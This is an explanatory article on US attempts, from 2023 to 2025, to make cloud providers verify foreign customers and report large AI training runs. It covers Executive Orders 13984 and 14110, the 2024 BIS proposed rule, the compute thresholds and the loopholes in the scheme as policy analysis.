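# United States attempts to make cloud providers report on AI training, 2023 to 2025

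## How computing power is rented and why governments look to the provider

Between 2023 and 2025 the United States government tried several times to make companies that rent out computing power identify their foreign customers and report those who train large artificial intelligence (AI) models. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order, and a year later it set conditions for data centers abroad in the AI Diffusion Rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the department never finished the proposed rule, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A narrower export rule on the remote use of chips took effect in November 2026. All of these measures depended on the company between the chipmaker and the model developer.

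### What a customer rents

A cloud provider owns or operates data centers and sells time on the computers inside them. The relevant product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which provides processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. It differs from software as a service, such as web email, where the seller chooses the software and the customer only uses it.

Three companies sell most of the world's cloud infrastructure. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, of which Amazon took 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share of 61% was slightly below the 63% reported for a year earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Some of the newcomers are also AI developers, including SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI in 2026 and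 had 3% of the market, and Anthropic, which had 2%. These shares cover every kind of cloud work, so they are only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips.

Some customers buy computing power to resell it. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, proposed a rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person who opens an account with a US provider and then supplies IaaS from it to someone else. The US provider's account is with the reseller, but the person running software on the machines may be the reseller's customer. BIS warned that resellers might not track their customers' identities, which makes it harder for investigators to use legal demands to find out who was using the machines.

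A large training run, in which a model learns from data, uses thousands of specialized chips at once. Each computer, or node, holds several chips, and fast network links join the nodes into a cluster that can work on a single calculation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes two usual rental terms: on-demand nodes, billed by units ranging from seconds to hours, and reserved nodes, rented for days to months. Clusters for the largest models are rarely available on demand. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that the chips are scarce, that an order of this size costs tens of millions of dollars, and that customers usually have to negotiate it with a sales team. The provider therefore tends to know about a large training cluster before it is put to use.

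The provider often runs its own software beneath the customer's to divide up the machines and keep customers apart. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer rents the whole machine and is responsible for all the software on it. The provider then has fewer ways to take measurements inside the machine, but it still controls the network.

### Counting computing power

An operation is a single arithmetic step, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of operations, and the 2023 order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's capacity in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when officials drafted these measures, can perform about 989 trillion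 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

To get from chips to the size of a run, a provider needs two more figures, the length of the run and the chips' utilization, meaning the share of their rated speed that they reach in practice:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds × utilization

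At 34% utilization, one H100 performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 would take about 38,000 of them. Heim and colleagues give around 60,000 for the same period and utilization, which is too high at the chip's rated 16-bit speed. A provider that bills by the chip-hour has every number in the formula except utilization, and it can assume 100% to get an upper limit on the operations a customer could have run. That limit may be far above the largest single run. Egan and Heim estimate that developers use two to four times the computing power of the final training run, because they test and refine designs along the way.

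### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues used published privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers to work out what providers normally know about their customers. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
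| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node data | How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | Usually not, by design | The provider does not normally look |

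Providers therefore have much better records of their machines than of the people who rent them. In 2021, the Commerce Department asked for comments on an earlier plan for identity checks. Respondents said that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. A sales contract for a large cluster gives the provider more information about the customer, but the signer may be a reseller or a shell company.

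It is even harder for a provider to tell what a customer is using the chips for, because training a model and serving a finished one to millions of users can both occupy a great many of them. Egan and Heim concede that a provider would struggle to verify what a customer says about its plans. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to leave recognizable traces, including a fairly constant load on tens of thousands of chips, regular patterns of traffic between nodes and little traffic with the outside internet. They cite research in which software trained on such measurements told AI workloads of ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. But the researchers generated most of the examples themselves, on a small range of hardware, and did not try to disguise any of them. Heim and colleagues note that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent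 customer to a regulator.

A provider would have to inspect a customer's confidential code and data to answer more detailed questions, such as which data went into a model. "Confidential computing", which uses protected areas built into the chips, might one day let a customer prove a particular fact about a training run without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered the technique unproven for this purpose.

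### The gap in the chip controls

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine what goods, software and technology need a license to leave the United States or change hands abroad. The restrictions applied to the physical chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one in a data center outside China.

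This followed from a position that BIS had taken long before anyone trained large language models. In an advisory opinion, a letter applying its regulations to facts an inquirer has described, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that let customers run programs on distant computers. It concluded that the EAR did not cover the service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user," so the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a customer exported the results of a computation, the provider would not ordinarily count as the exporter.

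BIS kept one exception, under which a provider would need a license if it knew that its service would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability. But the inquirer had told BIS that the provider could not see what application a customer was running, and a provider in that position would seldom know this. Treasury Department sanctions could apply separately.

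The opinion also addressed an existing rule that let exporters send certain computers abroad without an individual license so long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which a customer's work might move among many machines and nobody could tell which one was running it. That reasoning fits a reserved training cluster poorly, because the provider assigns particular machines to one customer for weeks or months.

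Five years later, an inquirer asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about online stores whose customers use software on the seller's server without downloading it. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning and found no export of software, though it allowed that technology might be exported in such an arrangement. The lawyer DeButts (2014) counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services. It did not concern AI chips, but it confirmed the 2009 principle. The practical result, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), was that until November 2026 US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license.

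### The case for using providers, and its limits

Egan and Heim proposed to address the gap by monitoring rented chips and restricting particular customers where necessary. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access, which a 2023 bill in Congress would have imposed, because they thought it would take business from US providers and push China toward its own suppliers. They argued that a seller cannot recall an exported chip or control its use, whereas a cloud provider can end a customer's access to rented chips by closing the account.

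Egan and Heim's scheme borrows the know-your-customer check from banking. The government would set a threshold near the computing power used to train leading models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer approaching it would have to document its incorporation, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and describe in broad terms what it wanted the computing power for. The provider would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks. They expected the burden to be light, since most customers would use far less than the threshold, and only a handful of developers would clearly exceed it.

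The following year, Heim, Fist and their coauthors widened the argument, proposing four jobs for cloud providers: securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report about themselves, and enforcing rules by limiting or ending service. Airlines similarly check passengers' identities and can refuse boarding. If a developer reported that it was training several small models, for example, the provider might check whether its pattern of use was consistent with that. The coauthors wanted such checks to cover American developers of the most advanced models too.

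Both papers acknowledge weaknesses in this approach. A high threshold misses small models that may be dangerous in a narrow field, such as some used in biochemistry. A customer might also divide a run among several providers, each of which would see only an unremarkable share, and antitrust law may restrict how much information competing providers can share. Heim and colleagues answer that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the computing power of the last, so a developer trying to stay below a threshold set just above current models would need more than ten capable providers. This argument is persuasive for a developer aiming well beyond the threshold, but less so for one that wants to pass it modestly, because a run of twice the reportable size would need only three providers if the developer moved the partly trained model from one to the next. Heim and colleagues therefore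 want providers to watch the rate of use as well as the total.

When a developer owns the data center, no independent company is in a position to observe the training. Heim and colleagues warn that such firms, and providers with close financial ties to a developer, have a motive to collude on false reports. They suggest outside inspection and protection for whistleblowers. This problem is harder to treat as a special case now that AI developers are among the largest cloud sellers.

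Blue and Shankar (2024), in *Cloud Wars*, objected that foreign companies might see American identity checks as a first step toward controlling their access, and turn to Chinese or other providers. They also thought that publishing a precise threshold would show evaders exactly what level to stay below. Egan and Heim largely accept the first point. They think that the United States could start alone because its providers are so large, but that a scheme without other countries would become less effective over time.

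### From executive order to enforcement

None of these proposals binds a provider until the government turns it into law. The reporting measures began with executive orders, in which the president instructs federal officials. The orders on cloud customers rested chiefly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Their cloud provisions directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations and placed no duty on providers directly. A later president can revoke an executive order, Congress can override it by statute, and a court can block it if it exceeds the president's powers.

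The department may then publish an advance notice with questions, followed by a proposed rule with draft text for comment. For the identity checks, an order of January 2021 led to an advance notice that September, but the proposed rule came out only in January 2024. Companies do not have to obey a proposed rule, and the department can withdraw it or leave it unfinished.

A final rule is binding. An interim final rule, which BIS used in November 2026, is binding immediately, while the agency is still taking comments. An agency ordinarily has to publish a new proposal, take comments and give reasons to repeal a binding rule. Congress has exempted export controls from most of that procedure, so BIS can replace its rules quickly. Congress can cancel a recent rule by a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Courts can strike down a rule that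 goes beyond the statute that authorizes it, although Congress has limited their review of export controls.

Enforcement is a separate decision. Officials choose which violations to investigate and penalize, and an agency's leaders can announce that they will not enforce a rule that is still in effect. They don't need a vote in Congress or a public comment period, and courts seldom force an agency to act.

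## The executive orders of 2021 and 2023

Cloud reporting began as a measure against hackers. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021). The order does not mention AI. In it, Trump found that foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data and attack critical infrastructure. They could destroy the evidence and move to other servers before investigators obtained any records. Buying through a foreign reseller made them even harder to trace. O'Brien (2021), Trump's national security adviser, called this a longstanding loophole that the order would close.

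IEEPA requires a declared emergency, and Trump relied on the one President Obama had declared in April 2015 over "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities." The 2021 order defines such activities as unauthorized attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. This definition became important in 2023, when President Biden based the AI reporting duty on the same emergency.

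### Identity checks and special measures

Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose regulations under which American cloud providers would verify the identity of foreign account holders, both when they opened an account and while they kept it. Providers would have to hold at least these records:

- name, address and national identification number
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
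- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access

The department could exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer, for instance if a provider already followed good security practices to prevent abuse.

The definitions are broad enough to cover free trials, virtual servers and whole rented machines. A "United States" provider is any US person who offers such a service. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and any company organized under American law, along with its foreign branches. Everyone else is a foreign person. A company's status therefore depends on where it is incorporated or located, regardless of who owns it. Under this wording, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Delaware is a US person, while a French company with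 no American presence is foreign. Biden's order later adopted the same definitions, so the same distinction would have applied to the AI reporting duty.

The order also allowed "special measures," which resemble sanctions. The commerce secretary could ban or restrict accounts for everyone in a foreign country if a significant number of people there were reselling or obtaining American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The secretary could do the same to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before acting, the secretary had to consult other departments and weigh the harm to American providers' competitiveness and to legitimate business.

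No special measure could take effect until 180 days after the department issued final rules on identity checks. The department never finished those rules, so it could never use its power to cut off customers.

### The 2021 request for comments

Biden took office the next day. He quickly reversed many of Trump's late orders but kept this one after several large cyberattacks, according to Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021). Some observers believed that resellers had played a part in an attack on Microsoft's Office 365 software.

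The 180-day deadline passed on July 18, 2021, without a proposal. On September 24 the Department of Commerce published an advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), with questions for the industry to answer by October 25. The department asked whether providers collected information on the true users behind a reseller, what it would cost to start, and how a provider could establish which country a customer was in. It also asked whether European and Californian privacy law would be an obstacle, and whether it should audit providers regularly or only after tracing an attack to one of them.

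Another question was whether providers could check their foreign customers without also checking American ones. This is difficult because, unless a provider has a reliable sign of whether a new customer is foreign, it has to ask everyone.

The department received 21 replies, which the Bureau of Industry and Security summarized when it published its proposal in January 2024. Many respondents supported record-keeping, and they generally accepted that providers should verify all prospective customers. Some thought the rules would fail because capable hackers know how to get around identity checks. Most expected the rules to burden providers, and several wanted each provider to be free to fit its checks to its own risks. Respondents disagreed about exemptions. Many hoped to avoid the costs by following a published set of best practices, while others thought any exemption would defeat the order's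 purpose. Some warned that the mere threat of special measures would send foreign customers to foreign providers.

Respondents also argued that the term "US person" should not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. A provider may run its data centers abroad through such subsidiaries. If the definition excludes them, a customer training an AI model might avoid the checks by signing with the local subsidiary.

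By the time the department proposed a rule, it had a second order to carry out.

### What Biden ordered on cloud training

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. The order covers subjects from civil rights to immigration, and section 4.2 contains the reporting duties. In a letter to Congress that day, the White House said that subsections 4.2(c) and (d), on cloud providers, rested on IEEPA and the 2015 cyber emergency.

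The choice of emergency limited the duty to certain AI models and customers. Subsection (c) concerns any large AI model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity," so a model that could help design a biological weapon would not qualify for that reason alone. The duty covers only foreign customers because IEEPA is a law about dealings with foreigners.

Under section 4.2(c)(i), the commerce secretary had 90 days to propose regulations requiring a provider to report when a foreign person "transacts" with it to train such a model. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The secretary could add other items, but the order itself did not require the model's purpose, training data or the results of any safety tests.

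The reporting duty in this clause doesn't depend on suspicion. A provider would have had to report a Canadian university in the same way as a Chinese military laboratory, and either customer could have gone ahead with its training run. The clause doesn't specify whether the report is due before, during or after training. The duty also depends on the purpose of the rental, which the provider may know only from what the customer tells it, and the clause doesn't specify how the provider should find out. BIS tried to fill both gaps in its January 2024 draft.

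Section 4.2(c)(ii) extended the duty to foreign resellers through their contracts. The United States has limited means of compelling a foreign company to file reports, but it can regulate the American provider that supplies it. The regulations would therefore have required providers to bar a foreign reseller from offering their services unless it reported each foreign customer's large training run to the provider, which would pass the report to the department. The scheme would not have covered a foreign company that rented out its own chips, because it was not reselling an American provider's services.

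Section 4.2(d) did the same for identity checks. Providers would have to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of foreign customers, including sub-lessees. The list of records closely follows the 2021 list but omits the national identification number. The secretary could exempt particular resellers, types of account or types of customer. Section 4.2(e) gave the secretary the president's IEEPA powers for these purposes.

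The deadline for the training reports was Sunday, January 28, 2024, and BIS published its proposal the next day. The proposal also covered the resellers' identity checks, which were not due until late April, and the checks on providers' own customers, which were two and a half years late. Biden had set no date for a final rule, so a proposal was enough to meet his deadlines.

### The interim conditions in chips and days

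Biden left it to the secretary to decide which models had the relevant capabilities, and to revise that decision as necessary. Until then, section 4.2(c)(iii) supplied a test with two conditions, and a model had to meet both:

- Training the model requires more than 10^26 operations.
- The training takes place on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Its machines must all be in a single data center, "transitively connected" by links of more than 100 gigabits per second.

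"Transitively connected" means that a chain of such links joins every machine to every other, so each pair does not need a direct link.

To see how large this cluster is, divide its capacity by that of one H100 at 16-bit precision:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

At its full rated speed, the cluster would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach the operations threshold. At a more realistic 40% utilization, it would take 29 days. The table gives the times for other cluster sizes and for a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has since proposed.

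| H100s in the cluster | Maximum operations per second | Days to 10^25 at 40% | Days to 10^26 at 40% | Large enough for the cluster condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 12 | 117 | No |
| 50,000 | 4.9 × 10^19 | 6 | 59 | No |
| About 101,000 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 3 | 29 | Yes |
| 200,000 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 1.5 | 15 | Yes |

Because a run had to meet both conditions, the cluster condition excluded many runs that passed 10^26 operations. A customer with 50,000 H100s could reach 10^26 in two months without triggering a report. With 100,000 chips, just below the limit, it could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Two neighboring data centers with 60,000 chips each also would not have triggered a report, even if both were used to train the same model, because neither was large enough alone.

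There is a case for a condition on cluster size. A customer might accumulate 10^26 operations over several years of unrelated small jobs, and a provider that looked only at the total might mistake them for one large run. A provider also knows the cluster's size before training starts. But a limit of 10^20 operations per second is much higher than it needs to be, since a cluster a quarter of that size can complete a run of 10^26 operations in four months.

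The unit is also ambiguous, because the order refers to "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying the length of the numbers. If a provider counts the H100's 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast as its 16-bit ones, about 51,000 chips would meet the cluster condition. Nvidia's advertised speeds double again when the chip can skip certain zeros in a calculation, a technique called sparsity. Two providers with identical clusters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they had to report. The TPP measure in the export rules avoids the ambiguity about number length.

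### Criticism of the threshold

In May 2024 Blue and Shankar called the computing threshold an arbitrary sign of malicious activity. They compared it with the rules that make American banks report transactions above $10,000, and cited research putting the false alarm rate of such compliance programs at 95% to 98%. They preferred closer cooperation with cloud companies, which already have internal systems for detecting abuse. Their model for this cooperation was Microsoft's threat intelligence center, which shares information on hacking and fraud with the government.

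Officials cannot infer a customer's intentions from the size of a training run. The comparison with banking is less convincing, because banks file reports in very large numbers and almost no cloud customer would have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that this was more than all or virtually all models then in use had required. Most reports might still have concerned harmless customers, but officials could have read them all.

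Blue and Shankar also warned that developers might train models on scattered networks of connected devices instead of a large cloud cluster. This would have been very hard at 10^26 operations. If each device contributed 10 trillion useful operations per second, a 90-day run would need about 1.3 million devices, even without allowing for slow connections. Developers could have avoided a report far more easily by renting a cluster just under the limit.

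### How the numbers aged

A more serious problem appeared later, as developers learned to train better models with less computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the figures include the later stages of training as well as the initial run. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may well have passed the threshold.

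Under the interim test, a foreign customer with methods comparable to Anthropic's could have rented American chips and trained a model near the 2026 frontier without ever appearing in a report. It is uncertain how many customers have such methods. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A less efficient developer would need more operations for the same result and might still cross 10^26.

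McCandlish warned that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California bill on AI developers, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. BIS had expected the thresholds to rise, and in September 2024 it suggested that future updates might limit how many more companies had to report as AI development spread. Raising the thresholds would make sense if only the largest training runs were dangerous, but it is harder to justify once smaller runs produce frontier models.

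To make providers report smaller training runs, the secretary would have had to lower or remove the cluster condition as well as lower the operations threshold. At 40% utilization, about 3,300 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, but a cluster that size has only 3% of the capacity in the interim test. With both changes, providers would have had to monitor customers who rent a few thousand chips, a much larger group than the handful the drafters had in mind.

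Meanwhile, large clusters became more common. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equal to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is enough computing power for roughly 20 clusters of the size in Biden's order. The cluster condition therefore excluded fewer training runs over time, even as the operations condition excluded more of the important models.

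McCandlish wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of the model's training run. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Developers can measure all of these themselves, but a cloud provider can't without looking inside the customer's work. Any reporting duty for providers will therefore probably keep relying on chips and hours, even as these become a poorer guide to capability.

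### Developers and cluster owners reporting for themselves

Section 4.2(a) of the order required two groups to report on their own activities, rather than relying on cloud providers for information about American AI developers. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government ensure that industry can supply the national defense. The act lets the president demand information from any person for studies of industrial capacity, and it protects the answers as confidential.

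Companies developing "dual-use foundation models," large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process. They also had to report who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

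| | Cloud providers | Developers | Cluster owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | IEEPA | Defense Production Act | Defense Production Act |
| Subject of the report | A foreign customer's training run | The company's own models | The owner's own hardware |
| Interim trigger | More than 10^26 operations and a 10^20 cluster | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | A 10^20 cluster |
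| Minimum content | Customer's identity and existence of the run | Training plans, security, model weights, test results | Existence, location and total computing power |

The lower threshold for biological models applies only to developers. The cloud clauses omit it, which fits their legal basis, an emergency about cyberattacks. A cloud provider would not have had to report a foreign customer that trained a biological model with 10^24 operations, although an American developer would have had to report the same model.

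The Defense Production Act also worked faster. Biden told the secretary to "require" these reports within 90 days, but for cloud providers he asked only for proposed regulations. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models and collected their answers. No cloud provider ever had to file a report about a foreign customer under section 4.2(c).

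On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed making this reporting regular in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, published in the Federal Register. BIS justified the proposal on defense grounds, arguing that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI, so the government needs to know which American companies can build the most powerful models and how reliable and secure those models are.

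Under the draft, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, the company would confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

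The draft also changed the definition of a cluster. BIS dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center, so linked buildings could count as a single cluster. It raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and excluded sparsity from the calculation. It counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, as chipmakers usually do when rating their products. It still did not specify the bit length, so the choice between 51,000 and 101,000 H100s remained open.

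### What a cloud company would have reported

The January 2024 survey went to companies that developed models or planned to. This left out companies that only rented out computers, which the September draft would have covered as cluster owners. For example, such a provider expecting to open a cluster of 150,000 H100s in August would have had to notify BIS by April 15, in a notice covering plans up to mid-October. BIS could then have asked for the location and total capacity that the 2023 order required. The draft's list of topics for these questions is mostly about models, but BIS could have asked about other topics.

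The draft partly covered American providers' data centers abroad. It applied to companies organized under American law, "including foreign branches," but did not mention subsidiaries incorporated in other countries, an issue respondents had raised in 2021. It also did not define "acquiring" or "coming into possession" of a cluster, so a developer that reserved an entire cluster for a year might have had to report it along with the provider that owned it.

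The provider would not have had to name its tenants in these notices. An American tenant with a run above the threshold would have reported it separately as a developer, but the draft did not cover foreign tenants outside the United States. If one of them began a large run, officials would have known that the cluster existed and how powerful it was, but would have learned about the run only from a report under section 4.2(c). With all three kinds of report, officials could have compared the country's largest clusters with the training runs that developers and providers had disclosed, and asked about any unexplained capacity.

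The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked BIS to strengthen the draft reporting requirements. Its comments, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), recommended fuller quarterly reports on safety testing, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. The registry could have revealed clusters that their owners failed to report. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

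## The 2024 proposed rule: identifying foreign customers

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed one rule to carry out both executive orders. Part of it concerned reports on large AI training runs. Draft sections 7.302 to 7.307 would have made cloud providers identify their foreign customers, as Trump had ordered in 2021. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a page in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the draft text.

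Every US provider would have needed a written Customer Identification Program, a term from American bank regulation. The program would have described how the provider collected, checked and stored its customers' details. Providers could have adapted their programs to their size, products and risks, as long as they all met the same minimum requirements. The proposed rule set no minimum purchase, so it would have covered both a free trial and a cluster of 10,000 chips. The department expected to give providers a year to comply after a final rule.

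### One company opens an account

Suppose a software company in Singapore applies to a US provider for an account. Its founder owns 40% of the shares, one investor owns 25%, another owns 20%, and employees hold the rest. A hired chief executive with no shares runs the business.

The provider must first determine whether the company and all its beneficial owners are US persons. The draft defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. The founder and the first investor meet the ownership test, but the second investor does not. If five people owned 20% each, none would meet it. The chief executive probably meets the control test, although the department had not settled what "substantial control" meant and asked for comments.

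These tests would also have applied to customers incorporated in the United States. For instance, a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary would have faced identity checks on its account if an individual in China controlled it. The account would have been exempt if that individual lived in California, because anyone located in the United States counts as a US person.

The provider then collects information from the Singapore company and from each foreign beneficial owner. The required details closely match the 2021 order's list, including the log of each access. The proposed rule adds the customer's place of incorporation, its beneficial owners and the locations from which it will use the service. It omits national identification numbers because the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded, after reading the earlier comments, that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

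Next, the provider verifies this information using documents, other methods or both. The draft does not list which are acceptable. A provider might, for example, ask for a certificate of incorporation and passports, or compare the company's answers with a commercial database. It must reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. If it has doubts, it must ask for more information about the people who control the account, including those who sign for the company.

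The program would also have to cover failed checks, describing when the provider refuses an account, when a customer can use one under restrictions while checks continue, and when the provider closes it. Under the draft, a provider could keep an account open with additional monitoring even after the checks fail. The program would also need a remedy for honest customers who fail the checks or whose identities someone else has used.

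The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. The department thought investigators might need them for that long if they later suspected that the account had been used to host an attack. The customer would have to report any new beneficial owners, and the provider would periodically check that its information was still accurate.

The provider would normally keep the customer's records until investigators asked for them. Each year it would send the department a certification describing its program, with the number of its customers, a list of its foreign resellers and details of accounts it could not verify. The department would not approve programs in advance, but it could demand a copy within ten days and request an audit.

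### Foreign resellers

If the Singapore company instead rented American computing power from a reseller in Malaysia, the US provider would have to ensure that the reseller had its own written program with the same checks and records. The provider would also have to collect the reseller's certification each year, pass it to the department, and supply a copy of the reseller's program within ten days of a request.

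If a provider had evidence that a reseller was neglecting its customer identification program or making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the draft text would require it to take steps to close the reseller's account. The provider would then have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of abuse. The preamble, in which the department explains the draft, is stricter because it requires termination within 30 days of such evidence and does not mention a chance to fix the problem. The difference would matter to the reseller's innocent customers, who might have a month to move their work elsewhere.

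US resellers would count as providers and have the same duties, although they could adopt their supplier's customer identification program by agreement. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centers and domain registries, objected that resellers would have to reveal valuable customer lists to their suppliers. This seems to overstate the requirement, because each reseller would identify its own customers and the certifications it sent to its supplier would mostly contain descriptions and totals.

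### Subsidiaries abroad

Several respondents argued in 2021 that foreign subsidiaries of American providers should be exempt, and the department agreed. According to the preamble, such a subsidiary, which is a separate company incorporated abroad, is not a US provider. The rule would still have covered foreign branches.

The duty to identify a customer would have depended on which company owned the machines and which one signed the contract, both of which the provider could arrange. An American cloud company that ran a data center in Malaysia through a branch would have had to identify a Singapore customer, but if a Malaysian subsidiary owned the same machines and signed the contract, nobody would have had to. The subsidiary might still have counted as a foreign reseller if it sold its parent's capacity, since the definition does not exclude companies in the same group, but the notice does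 not discuss this possibility.

This gap matters more for AI training than for many other uses of the cloud. A website may need servers near its visitors, but a developer can train a model almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity. The export controls already allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, where the seller might well be a local subsidiary of an American provider. The draft's reporting requirement for training runs used the same definition of a provider, so it had the same gap.

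The department had a reason for restraint. A subsidiary must obey the privacy law of the country where it is incorporated, and American record-keeping rules could have conflicted with that law.

### The exemption and the special measures

A provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program." Under the program, the provider would watch for signs of hacking, such as unusual activity on an account, and respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. The provider's board or a senior manager would have to approve the program. Before granting an exemption, the commerce secretary would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs and consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared threat data with other companies. The secretary could revoke an exemption at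 any time.

No exemption would have covered the duty to report large training runs. Those reports would have had to name the customer and its ultimate owner, so an exempt provider would still have needed to identify a foreign company training a large model. In principle, exempt providers could have dropped routine checks on small customers while still checking the few that mattered most for AI.

The special measures follow the 2021 order, so they were still meant as a response to malicious cyber activity. Training a powerful model would not have been enough to justify one. Under the draft, the secretary would have to give written reasons and notify two congressional committees within ten days, and a measure would lapse after 365 days unless the secretary extended it.

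The notice is inconsistent about when providers would have to comply with a measure. The draft text gives them 180 days, while the preamble gives them 30. Even 30 days would be a long warning for hackers who can change servers quickly.

### What the department expected it to cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) estimated in its regulatory impact analysis of the draft that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The low figure covers only a core group of cloud providers. The high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the department thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

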